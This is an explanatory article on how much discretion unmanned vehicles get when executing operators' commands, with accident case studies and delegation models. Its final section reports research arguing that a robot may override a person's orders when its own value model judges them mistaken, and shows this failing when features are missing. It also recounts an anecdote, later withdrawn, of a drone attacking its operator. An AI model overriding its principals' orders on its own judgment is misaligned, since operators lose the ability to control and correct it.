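# Discretion and literal command execution in unmanned vehicles, and how operators convey intent

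## What an order to an unmanned vehicle settles and what it leaves open

An unmanned vehicle is a powered craft that travels by air, land or water with no human operator aboard. People use them to chart seabeds, inspect power lines, deliver parcels, carry passengers, clear mines and attack targets. A person still directs each one, whether with a hand controller at the edge of a field or from a control room in another country. Some vehicles do exactly what that person commands, while others work out part of the job for themselves, which makes it important that their choices match what the person intended.

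Several technical standards borrow their vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines an unmanned system as a powered physical system, with no operator aboard, that acts in the physical world to accomplish assigned tasks. The definition excludes missiles, rockets and artillery but includes stationary ground sensors, which raise few of the problems that vehicles do because they receive no orders about where to go.

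A vehicle with no operator aboard can still carry people, as a driverless taxi does. In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code applies function by function. If software steers while a crew on board tends the engines, the code can cover the steering but not the engines.

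### From the mission down to the rudder

For example, the operator of a small survey boat in a harbour might give it one order: survey the channel between two buoys by 14:00. The boat carries a sonar and runs parallel lines over the area, measuring a strip of seabed on each pass.

Several layers lie between that sentence and any movement of the boat. NIST defines the mission as the highest-level task assigned to the vehicle. It breaks down into smaller tasks: leave the dock, reach the first buoy, run the lines, come home. Running the lines requires a route, say eight lines, which the boat stores as a list of waypoints, or positions to reach in order. The autopilot uses the route to work out the boat's motion, a heading and speed for the next few seconds. The heading and speed then become signals to the actuators, the motors that set the rudder angle and propeller speed. *The Role of Autonomy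 in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that many military vehicles of the time used automation mainly in the lower layers, to turn waypoints into trajectories and control actions.

The operator's sentence doesn't specify the line spacing, the speed, which end to start from, or the minimum depth under the hull. Even a coordinate is incomplete on its own, because NIST defines a waypoint as a place through which the vehicle must pass "within a given tolerance", and the operator may never enter that tolerance. The survey strips overlap as planned if the tolerance is two metres, but at twenty metres neighbouring strips may miss each other and leave seabed unmeasured, even though the boat has reached every waypoint.

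Designers set some of the values missing from an order before the boat is launched, planning software computes others when the order arrives, and the operator sets the rest at the screen. What the software computes depends partly on choices engineers made earlier. The Defense Science Board points out that a program can act only on the information it has, in the time available for computing, with the algorithms it contains, and concludes that designers determine how independent a vehicle is.

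Christopher Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by teams of unmanned combat aircraft. When the operator selects a mission called "airfield denial", the software applies a template in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may also suppress air defences before or during the attack. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can specify everything else, such as which aircraft to use and whether they fly in together or dispersed, or leave it to the software. With the template supplying the rest, as few as five selections produced a workable plan for several aircraft. Miller had not yet run rigorous trials with operators, so it remained unclear whether these were the plans commanders would have wanted.

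Templates also contain assumptions. The one for airfield denial starts with a take-off, which makes no sense if the aircraft is already circling in a holding pattern. Miller lists getting the software to allow for such circumstances among the problems still to solve.

### Command, intent and discretion

A *command* is an instruction the vehicle receives, from a nudge of a joystick to a whole mission. The *operator* is the person with authority to direct the vehicle, by steering it, supervising it or setting its mission. (NIST splits this role between an "operator", who drives or helps the vehicle, and a "supervisor", who assigns its missions.) *Intent* is the result the operator wants and why they want it. A command may include only part of this.

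Armed forces use "intent" more narrowly. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on Australian doctrine, in which a commander's intent is a brief statement telling subordinates what an operation is for, how it should proceed and what situation it should end in. This statement underlies mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them choose how. An operator who clicks on a chart has intent in the wider sense, even if none of it reaches the vehicle.

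*Discretion* is the set of choices the vehicle may make without a further command. *Literal execution* means doing exactly what a command says, whether or not it still serves the operator's intent. Both terms apply to a specific layer of control. For example, a boat that follows its waypoints to the metre executes its route literally, but it has discretion over its motion because it picks its own rudder angles.

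How much an order settles depends on its form. Miller distinguishes orders that name a goal from orders that lay down a plan. A subordinate given a goal must achieve it by any available means, while one given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome; in either case, it must report if it cannot. "Produce a complete chart of the channel" is a goal; "run these eight lines" is a plan, and a boat that runs all eight has carried it out even if its sonar is faulty. Miller also describes three elements that an operator can add to an order. A constraint is a condition the vehicle must keep to whatever else it does, such as staying out of the ferry lane. (Miller's own constraints are only things to avoid.) A stipulation is something the vehicle must include, such as starting at the northern buoy. A policy ranks outcomes by value, for example by putting coverage ahead of punctuality.

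### Steering, following and supervising

Operators direct vehicles in three broad ways, and vehicles commonly switch between them by changing *mode*, the setting that determines who or what is in control.

In remote piloting, a person steers continuously. NIST distinguishes remote control, where the person watches the craft directly and the craft takes no initiative, from teleoperation, where the person relies on cameras or other sensors. The operator acts on their own intent from moment to moment, so if something blocks the way, they can steer around it without having to write down why.

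In waypoint following, the autopilot, not the operator, steers the vehicle from one stored position to the next. The route is based on what the operator believed about the harbour when drawing it, and it stays the same even if the harbour later changes.

Supervisory control works at a higher layer. A person sets goals, monitors progress and occasionally redirects the vehicle or takes over, while an onboard computer senses, decides and acts in between. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) identified a drawback early, which was that automation was creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. The one person who knows why the survey matters may therefore be looking at another screen when the survey boat has to choose.

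### Why one level of automation describes a vehicle poorly

The best-known scale for comparing these arrangements comes from work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers might divide the control of such craft and their manipulator arms. Their ten levels of automation run from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without consulting anyone. At the middle levels, the computer suggests an action, acts once the person approves, or acts unless the person stops it in time.

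The scale works tolerably well for one decision at one moment, but it causes trouble when people apply it to a whole vehicle. According to the Defense Science Board, Sheridan's taxonomy provided terms for the state of interaction at a given time during a mission, and later planners misread it as a way to assign each vehicle a single level. A mission consists of many functions, some of them running at once, and each can have its own division of labour, which may change between launch, transit and return. The Board judged the effort to define levels a waste of time and money that also produced brittle designs, because it focused attention on the computer rather than on the joint work of computer and operator.

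Ships show most plainly why a single number is a poor measure of a vehicle's discretion. The IMO code divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoidance of collision and grounding, and route execution, and lets each run in a different mode. Under the code, software may alter course to avoid another vessel and may stray from the planned track within preset limits. It may not use or modify a voyage plan until the master, the human responsible for the ship, has approved it, so it cannot choose the port on its own. It must also alert the master when conditions call for a departure from the plan.

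For a review of its existing rules, IMO (2018) sorted autonomous ships into degrees of autonomy numbered one to four, though it described the degrees as non-hierarchical and accepted that one ship might operate at several of them. Shipping Australia (2026) stresses that the 2026 code deals with operations and functions instead of assigning a degree to the whole ship. The code calls for a description of which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs each, and who supervises it and from where.

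Different scales also use the same numbers. NIST lists five "levels of control", adapted from NATO practice, that measure how much authority a control station holds. At level three, the station commands the vehicle's cameras and other payload but not its movement. Someone who hears only that an aircraft is "at level three" cannot tell whether the number describes the aircraft's freedom or the operator's authority.

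### A barge across the third line

The survey boat in the harbour has finished two of its eight lines. Partway along the third, a moored barge blocks its path.

If the boat executes the route literally, it drives at the barge, because the next waypoint is at the far end of the line. If its designers have added a constraint against collisions that outranks the route, the boat stops short. It has no command that covers the case, so it stays there as 14:00 approaches, with most of the channel unmeasured. A better design would also report that the boat cannot continue, as Miller's rule for plans requires. Taking the order literally at the mission layer does not solve the problem, because the boat cannot pass over the seabed beneath the barge, and a complete survey by 14:00 may be impossible whatever the boat does.

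A boat with discretion has better options. It could go around the barge, rejoin the line on the other side and finish the remaining lines on time, leaving a gap in the chart. It could leave the third line until last in case the barge has gone by then, at the risk of finishing late. Or it could make extra short passes close along both sides of the barge, shrinking the gap to little more than the barge's outline, and drop the eighth line, at the edge of the channel, to make up the time.

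Each of these is sensible for some operator. If a tanker is due at 14:30 and its pilot needs the depths, late data are useless and the boat should go around, marking the gap clearly. If 14:00 is just when the technician's shift ends, finishing late means paying some overtime for a fuller chart. If a ship lost an anchor near the third line that morning, that line is the reason for the survey, the eighth hardly matters, and the boat should make the close passes. The order also leaves open whether the boat may detour through clear water outside the channel, because "between two buoys" may only specify which seabed to measure, or may also forbid the boat to leave the channel.

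Better sensors would not resolve these questions. A good camera can distinguish a barge from a pier, and might detect mooring lines heavy enough to suggest a long stay. But the tanker, the shift and the anchor are facts about the operator's purposes, and they are available to the boat only if someone includes them in the order, builds them into the software or answers a question.

### Two ways to fail

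A vehicle can obey a command that the operator would have withdrawn. The boat that idles in front of the barge until 14:00 does this, since any operator who saw it would have sent it on to the fourth line. So does a boat that flawlessly surveys the wrong channel because the operator clicked the wrong buoy, or one that carries out yesterday's order this morning. The Defense Science Board describes the general problem as a trade-off between following a plan efficiently and detecting that it is no longer valid. The risk is that the vehicle gets locked into the wrong plan.

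The opposite failure is to depart from a command that the operator meant. The boat treats the barge as a routine obstacle, steers around it, and reports the survey as finished even though it missed the spot where the anchor lies. Both failures have led to real accidents. Either can produce *unintended execution*, an action that nobody with authority wanted at that moment, whether it results from a wrong, stray or outdated command or from the vehicle's own rule.

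Changing the boat's rules cannot by itself remove both failures. In the tanker case and the anchor case, the boat receives the same words and detects the same barge, so a fixed rule that works only from those inputs produces the same action in both, and in one of them it is wrong. The one real advantage of literal execution here is that an operator can predict it. Miller holds that a supervisor who delegates must know the subordinate's limits and give more explicit instructions where its abilities are in doubt. An operator who knows that the boat will stop at any obstruction can plan for that, but has to think of the barge before the boat leaves the dock.

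## Accidents from literal execution and from the vehicle's own choices

An operator can plan around a vehicle that follows every command literally, but only if the operator meant to send every command it receives. On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a US Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, dived into the California desert because it obeyed a command from people who did not know it was in the air.

### A termination signal from another range

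The aircraft had left Edwards Air Force Base on the eighteenth flight of its test programme and flown over the neighbouring China Lake range. It carried a flight termination system, a radio receiver that lets safety staff bring down an out-of-control aircraft before it strays over a populated area. Although the aircraft was under control, it pitched over and fell from 41,000 feet twenty minutes after take-off, according to Air Force findings reported by AP (1999). Mark Thompson of *Time* wrote that it shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral, in view of the crewed F-16 following it. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that it crashed inside a restricted area and injured nobody.

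The command came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, more than 250 kilometres away. Staff there were testing a termination transmitter to prepare for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month, according to Flight International (2000). *Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the flight tests (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), found that the Nellis staff did not know about the flight over China Lake and that the aircraft responded as its designers had intended. The aircraft carried out a command that neither the Nellis staff nor the crew at Edwards, who wanted the flight to continue, had meant for it.

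Its receiver responded to tones that identified neither the sender nor the aircraft. According to Guy Norris, who covered the crash soon afterwards, a monitor tone plays continuously, and if it stops, the aircraft returns and lands by itself. Another tone arms the termination system, and a third keeps the armed system from acting. In his account, the Nellis signal arrived during a banking turn that briefly cut off the signal preventing termination. According to AP's simpler version of the official findings, the aircraft lost the signal from Edwards at that height and picked up the next strongest, which came from Nellis. Flight International adds that no termination transmitter on the Edwards range was operating at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of a signal from Edwards. In all these versions, the receiver could not reject a valid sequence of tones from the wrong base.

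The signal could reach the aircraft because it was flying so high. Radio signals of this kind travel in nearly straight lines, so a ground transmitter reaches only aircraft above its horizon. From 5,000 feet the horizon is about 140 kilometres away, and from 41,000 feet it is about 400. The Air Force's rules did not allow for this. According to Flight International, they required staff to coordinate frequencies only within one training area, and Edwards and Nellis belonged to different ones.

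People who worked on the programme disagree about whether anyone broke those rules. Ryan, the company that built the aircraft and led the tests, had aborted a flight three days earlier and decided to repeat it on the Monday. The accident report faulted Ryan for not following the notification procedures for the revised mission. Some participants told Drezner and Leonard that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, but that the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave. Even if Ryan had given proper notice, Edwards might not have passed it on, because nothing required the two ranges to compare frequencies daily.

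Drezner and Leonard also point out that no person was in a position to disregard the command. A pilot ordered to destroy a healthy aircraft can question the order. But a termination system has to work on an aircraft whose other systems have failed, and one that waited for someone to confirm the order might not work when safety staff needed it. Literal execution was a reasonable choice for this function. The weakness was that anyone with the right transmitter could command the system.

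The Air Force halted Global Hawk flights for six weeks, stopped using that signal system and changed its frequency procedures. The NASA presentation *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) lists the crash among the events that led US test ranges to develop an encrypted termination system, which replaces plain tones with coded digital messages. An inadvertent termination in the Strategic Target System programme in November 2001 added to the case for it. Engineers studied possible designs from 2000 to 2002 and first flew production equipment on 9 July 2010, more than eleven years after the crash. By March 2011, they had used the new system in about 40 flight tests and 40 ground tests without a failure.

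### A taxi speed of 155 knots

On 6 December 1999 another Global Hawk in the same programme was damaged, this time because of a command in its own mission plan. Planners program a Global Hawk's whole flight beforehand, from take-off to the taxi after landing, so nobody steers it by hand. The plan also includes alternative endings in case something goes wrong.

According to Drezner and Leonard, this flight needed two of those alternatives. The crew ordered an early return because of a temperature problem in the avionics bay, the compartment that holds the aircraft's electronics. That order put the aircraft on a contingency plan, and heavy air traffic at Edwards then forced it onto a secondary one. It landed without trouble and came to a full stop. The crew wanted it to roll clear at normal taxi speed, but the plan commanded 155 knots (287 kilometres an hour). The Air Force later confirmed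 this figure, which appears in Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*. The aircraft accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off into the desert, collapsing its nose gear and damaging its sensors.

Liang (2000) reported in *Air Force* that the accident board blamed a bug in the automated planning program, which had put a speed of 155 knots into the plan at a waypoint on the ground. That is far too fast for taxiing, but the crew did not know it was in the plan when they commanded the aircraft to taxi. Drezner and Leonard describe a plan that made the aircraft accelerate and turn right as it would after take-off, and 155 knots is an unremarkable speed for an aircraft leaving the runway. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the program had filled the waypoint with values meant for a departure.

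The people who checked the plan missed the number because nobody had validated the taxi commands for that contingency. Negotiations over a mission could start 270 days before the flight, and writing and validating one plan took three to five weeks, with ten days set aside for validation. The Air Force's planning system was not designed for long missions with hundreds of waypoints. Test staff were working on five or more plans at a time, and the squadron of Air Force operators who helped them said afterwards that they had expected the planning to break down.

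Such an error can easily go unnoticed in a mission plan's alternative endings. Each ending needs its own sequence of commands, and a normal flight uses none of them, so a plan can work for many missions with a bad value in a branch that no aircraft has followed. The aircraft first uses that branch when something else has already gone wrong and the crew is busy.

Afterwards the programme changed how it validated mission plans and stopped all flight testing until March 2000. Ryan had led the tests while the Air Force Flight Test Center handled range safety at Edwards. The Center refused to guarantee safety under that arrangement and took over as the responsible test organisation in February. Participants still disagreed about whether Ryan's leading role had contributed to either accident. The programme also lost a camera system in each accident, so the Air Force's demonstrations of the aircraft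 ended without representative visible-light and infrared images.

### A waypoint loop in Baltimore

Both Global Hawks received a command that was wrong from the outset, but a correct command can also do harm if something moves into the vehicle's way. On 7 August 2024 in Baltimore, the unmanned boat VICAR 602 was following a loop of waypoints at six knots, as its operators had set it to do, when it hit a rowing scull and cut it in two. The US Coast Guard investigated the collision.

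The operators had switched off the VICAR 602's collision-avoidance function so that the boat would keep to its loop with an observation boat close by. The observation boat was inside the detection area, and the VICAR 602 would otherwise have treated it as an obstacle. With the function off, the VICAR 602 also did not respond to any other craft.

Unlike the survey boat that stopped for the barge, the VICAR 602 had no working constraint against collisions that could override its route, so the route alone determined where it went. The operators needed to exempt only one vessel, whose position they knew, from that constraint, but their action exempted every vessel.

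With the function off, people had to watch the water and stop the boat in time. Six knots is about three metres a second. If a scull approaches head-on at the same speed, a gap of 100 metres closes in about 16 seconds. In that time an observer must see the scull, realise that the unmanned boat will not turn, and send a command that the boat receives and acts on. The rowers are poorly placed to help because they sit with their backs to the direction of travel. They may also expect any motorboat to have someone at the helm who can see them.

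### A rule about distance, and a boat on a towline

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test of small unmanned boats at Channel Islands Harbor in California, one of them capsized the boat towing it out to sea and threw the towboat's captain into the water. The captain was not seriously injured. The operators clearly intended the unmanned boats to be towed passively until they were well offshore.

A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* said that, according to preliminary findings, an inadvertent command had turned on the unmanned boat's engine, and the boat then accelerated past the towboat and overturned it. The Navy did not respond when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or from a technical fault. On this account, the accident resembled the Global Hawk crash on a smaller scale, since in both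 cases the vehicle executed a stray command.

*Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a history of the Pentagon's adoption of AI for warfare, gives a fuller account in which the command was only the first thing to go wrong. The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, running control software from the defence contractor L3Harris. The crews had put the engines in neutral and switched off the autonomous mode, and a software lock was supposed to keep it off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent the boat a message that released the lock, and the autonomous mode came on.

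In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, which is a sensible precaution on the open sea. In the harbour, it could not comply because the towline kept it too close to the towboat. It pulled away, taking the towboat with it, then sped up, slowed down and swung back and forth across the towboat's bow until the towboat capsized. The captain had no means of taking control of the unmanned boat.

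The boat's discretion made the stray command much more dangerous. If the message had only started the engine, the boat would have pushed forward in a fixed way. Instead it triggered a rule that kept producing new movements for as long as the towboat was near, which meant for as long as the line held. No one on the dock had asked for those movements or would have predicted them from the message.

The 80-metre rule does not explain why, after the towboat capsized, the GARC turned back and headed towards it at speed, with the captain in the water nearby. A boat trying to keep its distance should have moved away, and Manson writes that the reason remains unclear. Another towboat captain drove between the GARC and the swimmer, and a third towboat picked the swimmer up, in an episode that lasted three minutes in all.

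An August 2025 Reuters report on the Navy's drone-boat programme offers one possible explanation. An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the accident blamed a mixture of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's own systems and the separate autonomy software installed on it. If the two were exchanging faulty information, the boat's movements may not have followed from any rule. The same person blamed the same causes for a collision a few weeks later, in which one drone boat stalled during a test and another struck it and vaulted over its deck.

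The Navy stopped work for a safety review and said it was adding procedures. According to Manson, engineers also fitted a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind and changed the boats to show prominently which mode they are in. He also reported that the competing companies began to share safety lessons. The button is meant to keep the mode from being turned on by accident, and the display is meant to help people notice sooner that it is on. Neither changes how the boat behaves under the distance rule if it is close to something when the mode starts. L3Harris stood by its software and said that the operator who made the mistake was not its employee. Reuters reported that the Pentagon unit behind the tests had indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with the company.

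### A drone that picked its own target

A drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 killed three civilians. Unlike the people with authority over the vehicles in the earlier accidents, those who launched the drone have not explained what they wanted it to do. This reconstruction of the strike comes from Ukrainian investigators, military officers and drone experts, whose findings Andrew Kramer reported for *The New York Times*.

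Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators programmed a Molniya, a small winged drone, to fly to a particular petrol station. The drone stayed on course by matching what its camera saw against stored images of the terrain. Near the station, it was to choose the exact point of impact itself, most likely a propane tank, because its developers had trained it to recognise such tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building close to the station, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

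The evidence that no person was guiding the drone is fairly strong, though much of it is indirect. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so investigators could examine its terrain images and code showing which kinds of object it would attack. Reporters photographed the modules from two other drones that had failed to explode. They did not publish images of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, so for that drone readers have to rely on statements by officials from one side in a war.

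The operators' exact intent is unknown. Ukrainian air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks in petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres, but Kramer found no clear reason for these targets. If the operators wanted to burn down a petrol station with people in it, the drone's choice of a tank matched their intent and only its steering failed. The deaths would then not be unintended execution in the sense used here, however unlawful the attack was. If the operators mainly wanted to find out whether the software could recognise a tank, they let a system they were still testing choose a target among civilians. Investigators cannot tell from the wreckage which was the case, because it preserves only what the operators programmed and not their reasons.

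Both armies already use drones that lock onto a target in the last stretch of flight, but a remote pilot sees the scene and selects the target first. A drone without an antenna makes that choice itself near the target, and no one can call it off if a bus pulls in at the pumps after launch. Supporters of AI-guided weapons reply that an artillery shell can't be recalled either and can't detect what it is about to hit, so a weapon with some ability to choose might do less harm. That argument depends on what developers train the weapon to spare, but the reported code concerned what to attack.

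Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. It was probably not the first time an autonomous drone had killed. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a battlefield test two years earlier. Their instructions were to destroy everything they encountered. A drone can hardly depart from an order that broad, since attacking any target it finds complies with it, but the order also leaves out every distinction the operators might have wanted the drone to make.

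A more famous story about a drone choosing its own target describes an event that never happened. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a London conference about an AI-controlled drone that attacked its own operator for repeatedly stopping it from destroying targets. News outlets reported this as the result of a simulation. The colonel then explained that it was a thought experiment, and the Air Force said it had run no such test. The story still illustrates a real concern about how designers specify goals.

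### Five causes of unintended execution

These accidents have five different causes, and a remedy for one of them often does nothing for the others.

Some accidents happen because a vehicle **acts on a command meant for another vehicle**, or for none. The Global Hawk lost in March 1999 is one example. Another accident involved two Shadow aircraft, small reconnaissance drones of the US Army. After one of them crashed on landing, the crew sent it a command to stop its engine. Its antenna had broken, so it never received the command, and the control station's software kept the command waiting for an acknowledgement. The crew then used that station to take over another Shadow that was coming in to land. The waiting command went to the new aircraft, which stopped its engine and crashed. The station needed to tie each command to one aircraft and discard it when the crew moved on to another. Encryption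 would not have helped, because the command came from an authorized station.

**Wrong value.** The right people send the command to the right vehicle, but it contains a number or place they did not intend, like the taxi speed of 155 knots. The vehicle behaves the same way whether the error came from a person or the planning software. A simple speed limit while the wheels are on the ground would have caught the taxi speed error, but such a limit would not catch a plausible mistake, such as surveying the wrong channel because someone clicked on the wrong buoy.

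**Changed surroundings.** In some accidents, the command was right when the operator gave it, but something then moved. The scull in Baltimore is the clearest example. Checking the plan more carefully beforehand helps little, because the plan contains no error. Either the vehicle has to detect the change and have permission to respond, or a person has to detect it and respond in time.

In an unintended-mode accident, people act on the belief that the vehicle is in one mode when it is in another. At Channel Islands Harbor, everyone on the water was treating the GARC as an inert hull under tow. A related fault can occur when one control station hands a vehicle to another whose switches are set differently. During a US Coast Guard trial of an Altair aircraft, the receiving station's fuel switch was in the wrong position. This had no effect until the station took control, when the engine immediately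 stopped. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine.

A vehicle's own rule can produce a harmful action in conditions its designers did not anticipate. The 80-metre rule depended on the boat being able to move away from whatever was near it. A US Navy helicopter drone, the Fire Scout, crashed on 4 November 2000 for a similar reason. Damage to its antennas had caused its radar altimeter to read two feet while it hovered at 500 feet. When commanded to land, it descended two feet, the software registered a touchdown, and the engine shut down as the rule required. The rule was sound if the altimeter was right. Designers can test for this kind of failure only when they can identify the assumptions behind a rule, and they are most likely to miss the ones that seem too obvious to write down.

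An accident can belong under more than one of these headings. The Channel Islands Harbor accident resulted from both an unintended mode and a rule that did not suit a boat under tow, and preventing either would probably have kept the towboat upright. The taxi accident resulted from a wrong value and a diversion into a part of the plan that nobody had checked. In Baltimore, other people moved into the boat's path, but the operators had already removed the function meant for that situation.

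The accidents also differ in how much the vehicle's discretion mattered. A boat permitted to leave its loop might have gone around the scull. More discretion would not have helped when an engine command reached the wrong Shadow, unless the aircraft could also refuse orders from its own control station. The accident at Channel Islands Harbor began when the boat gained some freedom to act, which the crews had not wanted it to have until it was out at sea.

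The cause of the Zaporizhzhia accident cannot be classified with confidence, because only the people who launched the drone know what they wanted it to do. If they wanted a tank destroyed, the closest fit is a flight path that did not account for a building, which is more a failure of steering than of choice. If they would have called off the attack after seeing who was at the station, the drone applied its training where they would not have wanted it to.

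## How much discretion to give the vehicle

Giving the vehicle more freedom to act would have prevented some of these accidents, and giving it less would have prevented others. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, usually with a manager and an employee in place of an operator and a vehicle. The manager, whom they call the principal, knows the goal but cannot see local conditions. The employee, or agent, sees the conditions but has a slightly different goal. Bengt Holmström, whose work includes *On The Theory of Delegation*, gave the problem its classical form, in which the principal chooses a set of permitted decisions and the agent picks the one it prefers.

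Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, analyse a principal who cannot promise payments that depend on what the agent decides. That assumption suits unmanned vehicles because payment cannot influence their choices, so the operator's main tool is the range of choices left open to the vehicle.

### A limit that beats both extremes

Suppose the survey boat has to run one line along the channel. The best path may lie to either side of the charted line, depending on where sandbanks have shifted and where other craft have moored. Before the boat leaves, the operator knows only that the best offset is between 30 metres to port and 30 metres to starboard, with every value equally likely. The boat can measure the best offset when it arrives. But its designers made it keep a wide margin from moored craft, which in this harbour lie to port, so it always aims 15 metres too far to starboard.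 The loss on each pass is the square of the distance, in metres, between the boat's path and the best one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

If the operator orders the boat to stay on the charted line, its error equals the best offset. That offset is equally likely to fall anywhere from −30 to +30 metres, so the average squared error is 30²/3, or 300. A boat that is free to choose always misses the best offset by exactly 15 metres, for a squared error of 15², or 225. Despite its bias, the boat does better on average when the operator lets it choose.

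The operator can also let the boat choose its offset but forbid it to go more than 15 metres to starboard. Half the time, the best offset is to port. The boat then aims for somewhere between 15 metres to port and 15 to starboard, so the limit has no effect and the loss is still 225. When the best offset is to starboard, the boat would aim for 15 to 45 metres to starboard, but the limit holds it at 15. The best offset in those cases is anywhere from 0 to 30 metres to starboard, so the boat is in the middle of the range and the loss averages 15²/3, or 75. The average across both halves is 150, half the loss under the fixed order.

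The limit helps because it restricts the boat only where its bias does more harm than its local information does good. When the boat selects an offset beyond 15 metres, the operator can infer that the best offset is somewhere to starboard, and 15 metres is the best single guess. Any other limit would waste more of the boat's local information if tighter, or admit more of its bias if looser. In general, if the best offset ranges over W metres on each side and the boat's bias is b, the best limit is W − b and the average loss is b² − 2b³/(3W). The limit tightens as the bias grows, until at 30 metres the boat has no choice and the fixed order is best. Without a limit, the boat does worse than the fixed order once its bias passes about 17 metres.

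This pattern does not depend on the convenient numbers. Alonso and Matouschek give conditions under which the best rule is to let the agent choose freely within an interval, and show that these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Their *Relational delegation* (2007) found that a simple threshold is optimal for small biases under any smooth distribution of circumstances.

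If the operator knows which way the boat leans, correcting the bias works better than limiting the boat's choices. The operator can subtract 15 metres from every choice and reduce the loss to zero, because the boat, unlike an employee, will not compensate for the correction. But if the other craft have moored on the starboard side that day, the boat leans to port, and the same correction doubles its error to 30 metres and raises the loss to 900. Limits of 15 metres on both sides give a loss of 150 whichever way the boat leans, because a boat that leans to starboard never aims more than 15 metres to port, and vice versa.

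Suppose the boat's sensors also misjudge the best offset by 10 metres, as often to port as to starboard. The loss from free choice rises to 225 plus 10², or 325, which is worse than the fixed order. Software could allow for the error by scaling every reading down by a quarter, the best adjustment of that kind, but this would only bring the loss back to 300. With the 15-metre limit the loss rises much less, because the limit also keeps many false readings from sending the boat too far to starboard.

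| Arrangement | Average loss, perfect sensing | Average loss, 10-metre sensing error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order to stay on the line | 300 | 300 |
| Free choice | 225 | 325 |
| Free choice up to 15 metres to starboard | 150 | 175 |

With the less accurate sensor, the best limit moves in to about 12 metres, though this improves the average loss by only about 3.

The example covers one kind of decision and assumes the operator knows the size of the bias. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when a person who is unsure of an agent's values and accuracy should delegate decisions to it. A person would be willing to delegate every possible decision only if they considered the agent's values almost identical to their own, because any remaining difference would matter in some decision. Delegating one type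 of decision can be worthwhile even when the values differ considerably, provided the agent is better informed.

Herrmann and colleagues point out that a capable agent may encounter different problems from those the person would have faced, which the offset example cannot show. A survey boat that is allowed to leave the channel to get round a barge will encounter rocks and anchor lines that a boat confined to the channel never does. A fair comparison has to include both these new problems and how well the boat handles the old ones.

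### When overriding an order serves the person who gave it

In the delegation model, the operator sets limits once and gives no further orders. Many operators instead send a series of orders, each of which reveals something about what they want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked whether a robot should use that information to override its latest order.

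In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot may comply or do something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, which for the survey boat might be the area covered, the time taken and the distance from moored craft. Only the person knows the weights. The probability that the person orders an action rises exponentially with the action's value, so the person sometimes makes mistakes, but serious ones less often than slight ones.

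An obedient robot carries out every order. Another kind of robot estimates the person's weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under them. Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot of this second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless the person never errs. It can always comply, so if its model is correct, it departs from an order only when it expects to gain. It can gain because any one order may be a mistake, but mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders. A more erratic person gives the robot more chance to improve on obedience, but the robot also needs more orders to learn that person's weights.

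The proof assumes that the robot's list of features is complete. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked some relevant features sometimes did worse than obedient ones. This could happen with the lost anchor in the harbour. Suppose the boat's model includes coverage, time and clearance, but nothing about anchors. The operator orders a second pass along the third line. The pass takes time and adds no coverage, so under the model, the order can only be a mistake, and the boat skips the pass the operator cares about most.

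Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than a correct model would have, because with many features, an odd order usually makes sense under some set of weights. The robot still outperformed a blindly obedient one in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure to include too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a way to detect a missing feature. The robot first obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. After each order, its software estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led to the same action. If the model is complete, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. Robots with this check did better than robots without it when features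 were missing, and equally well when none were.

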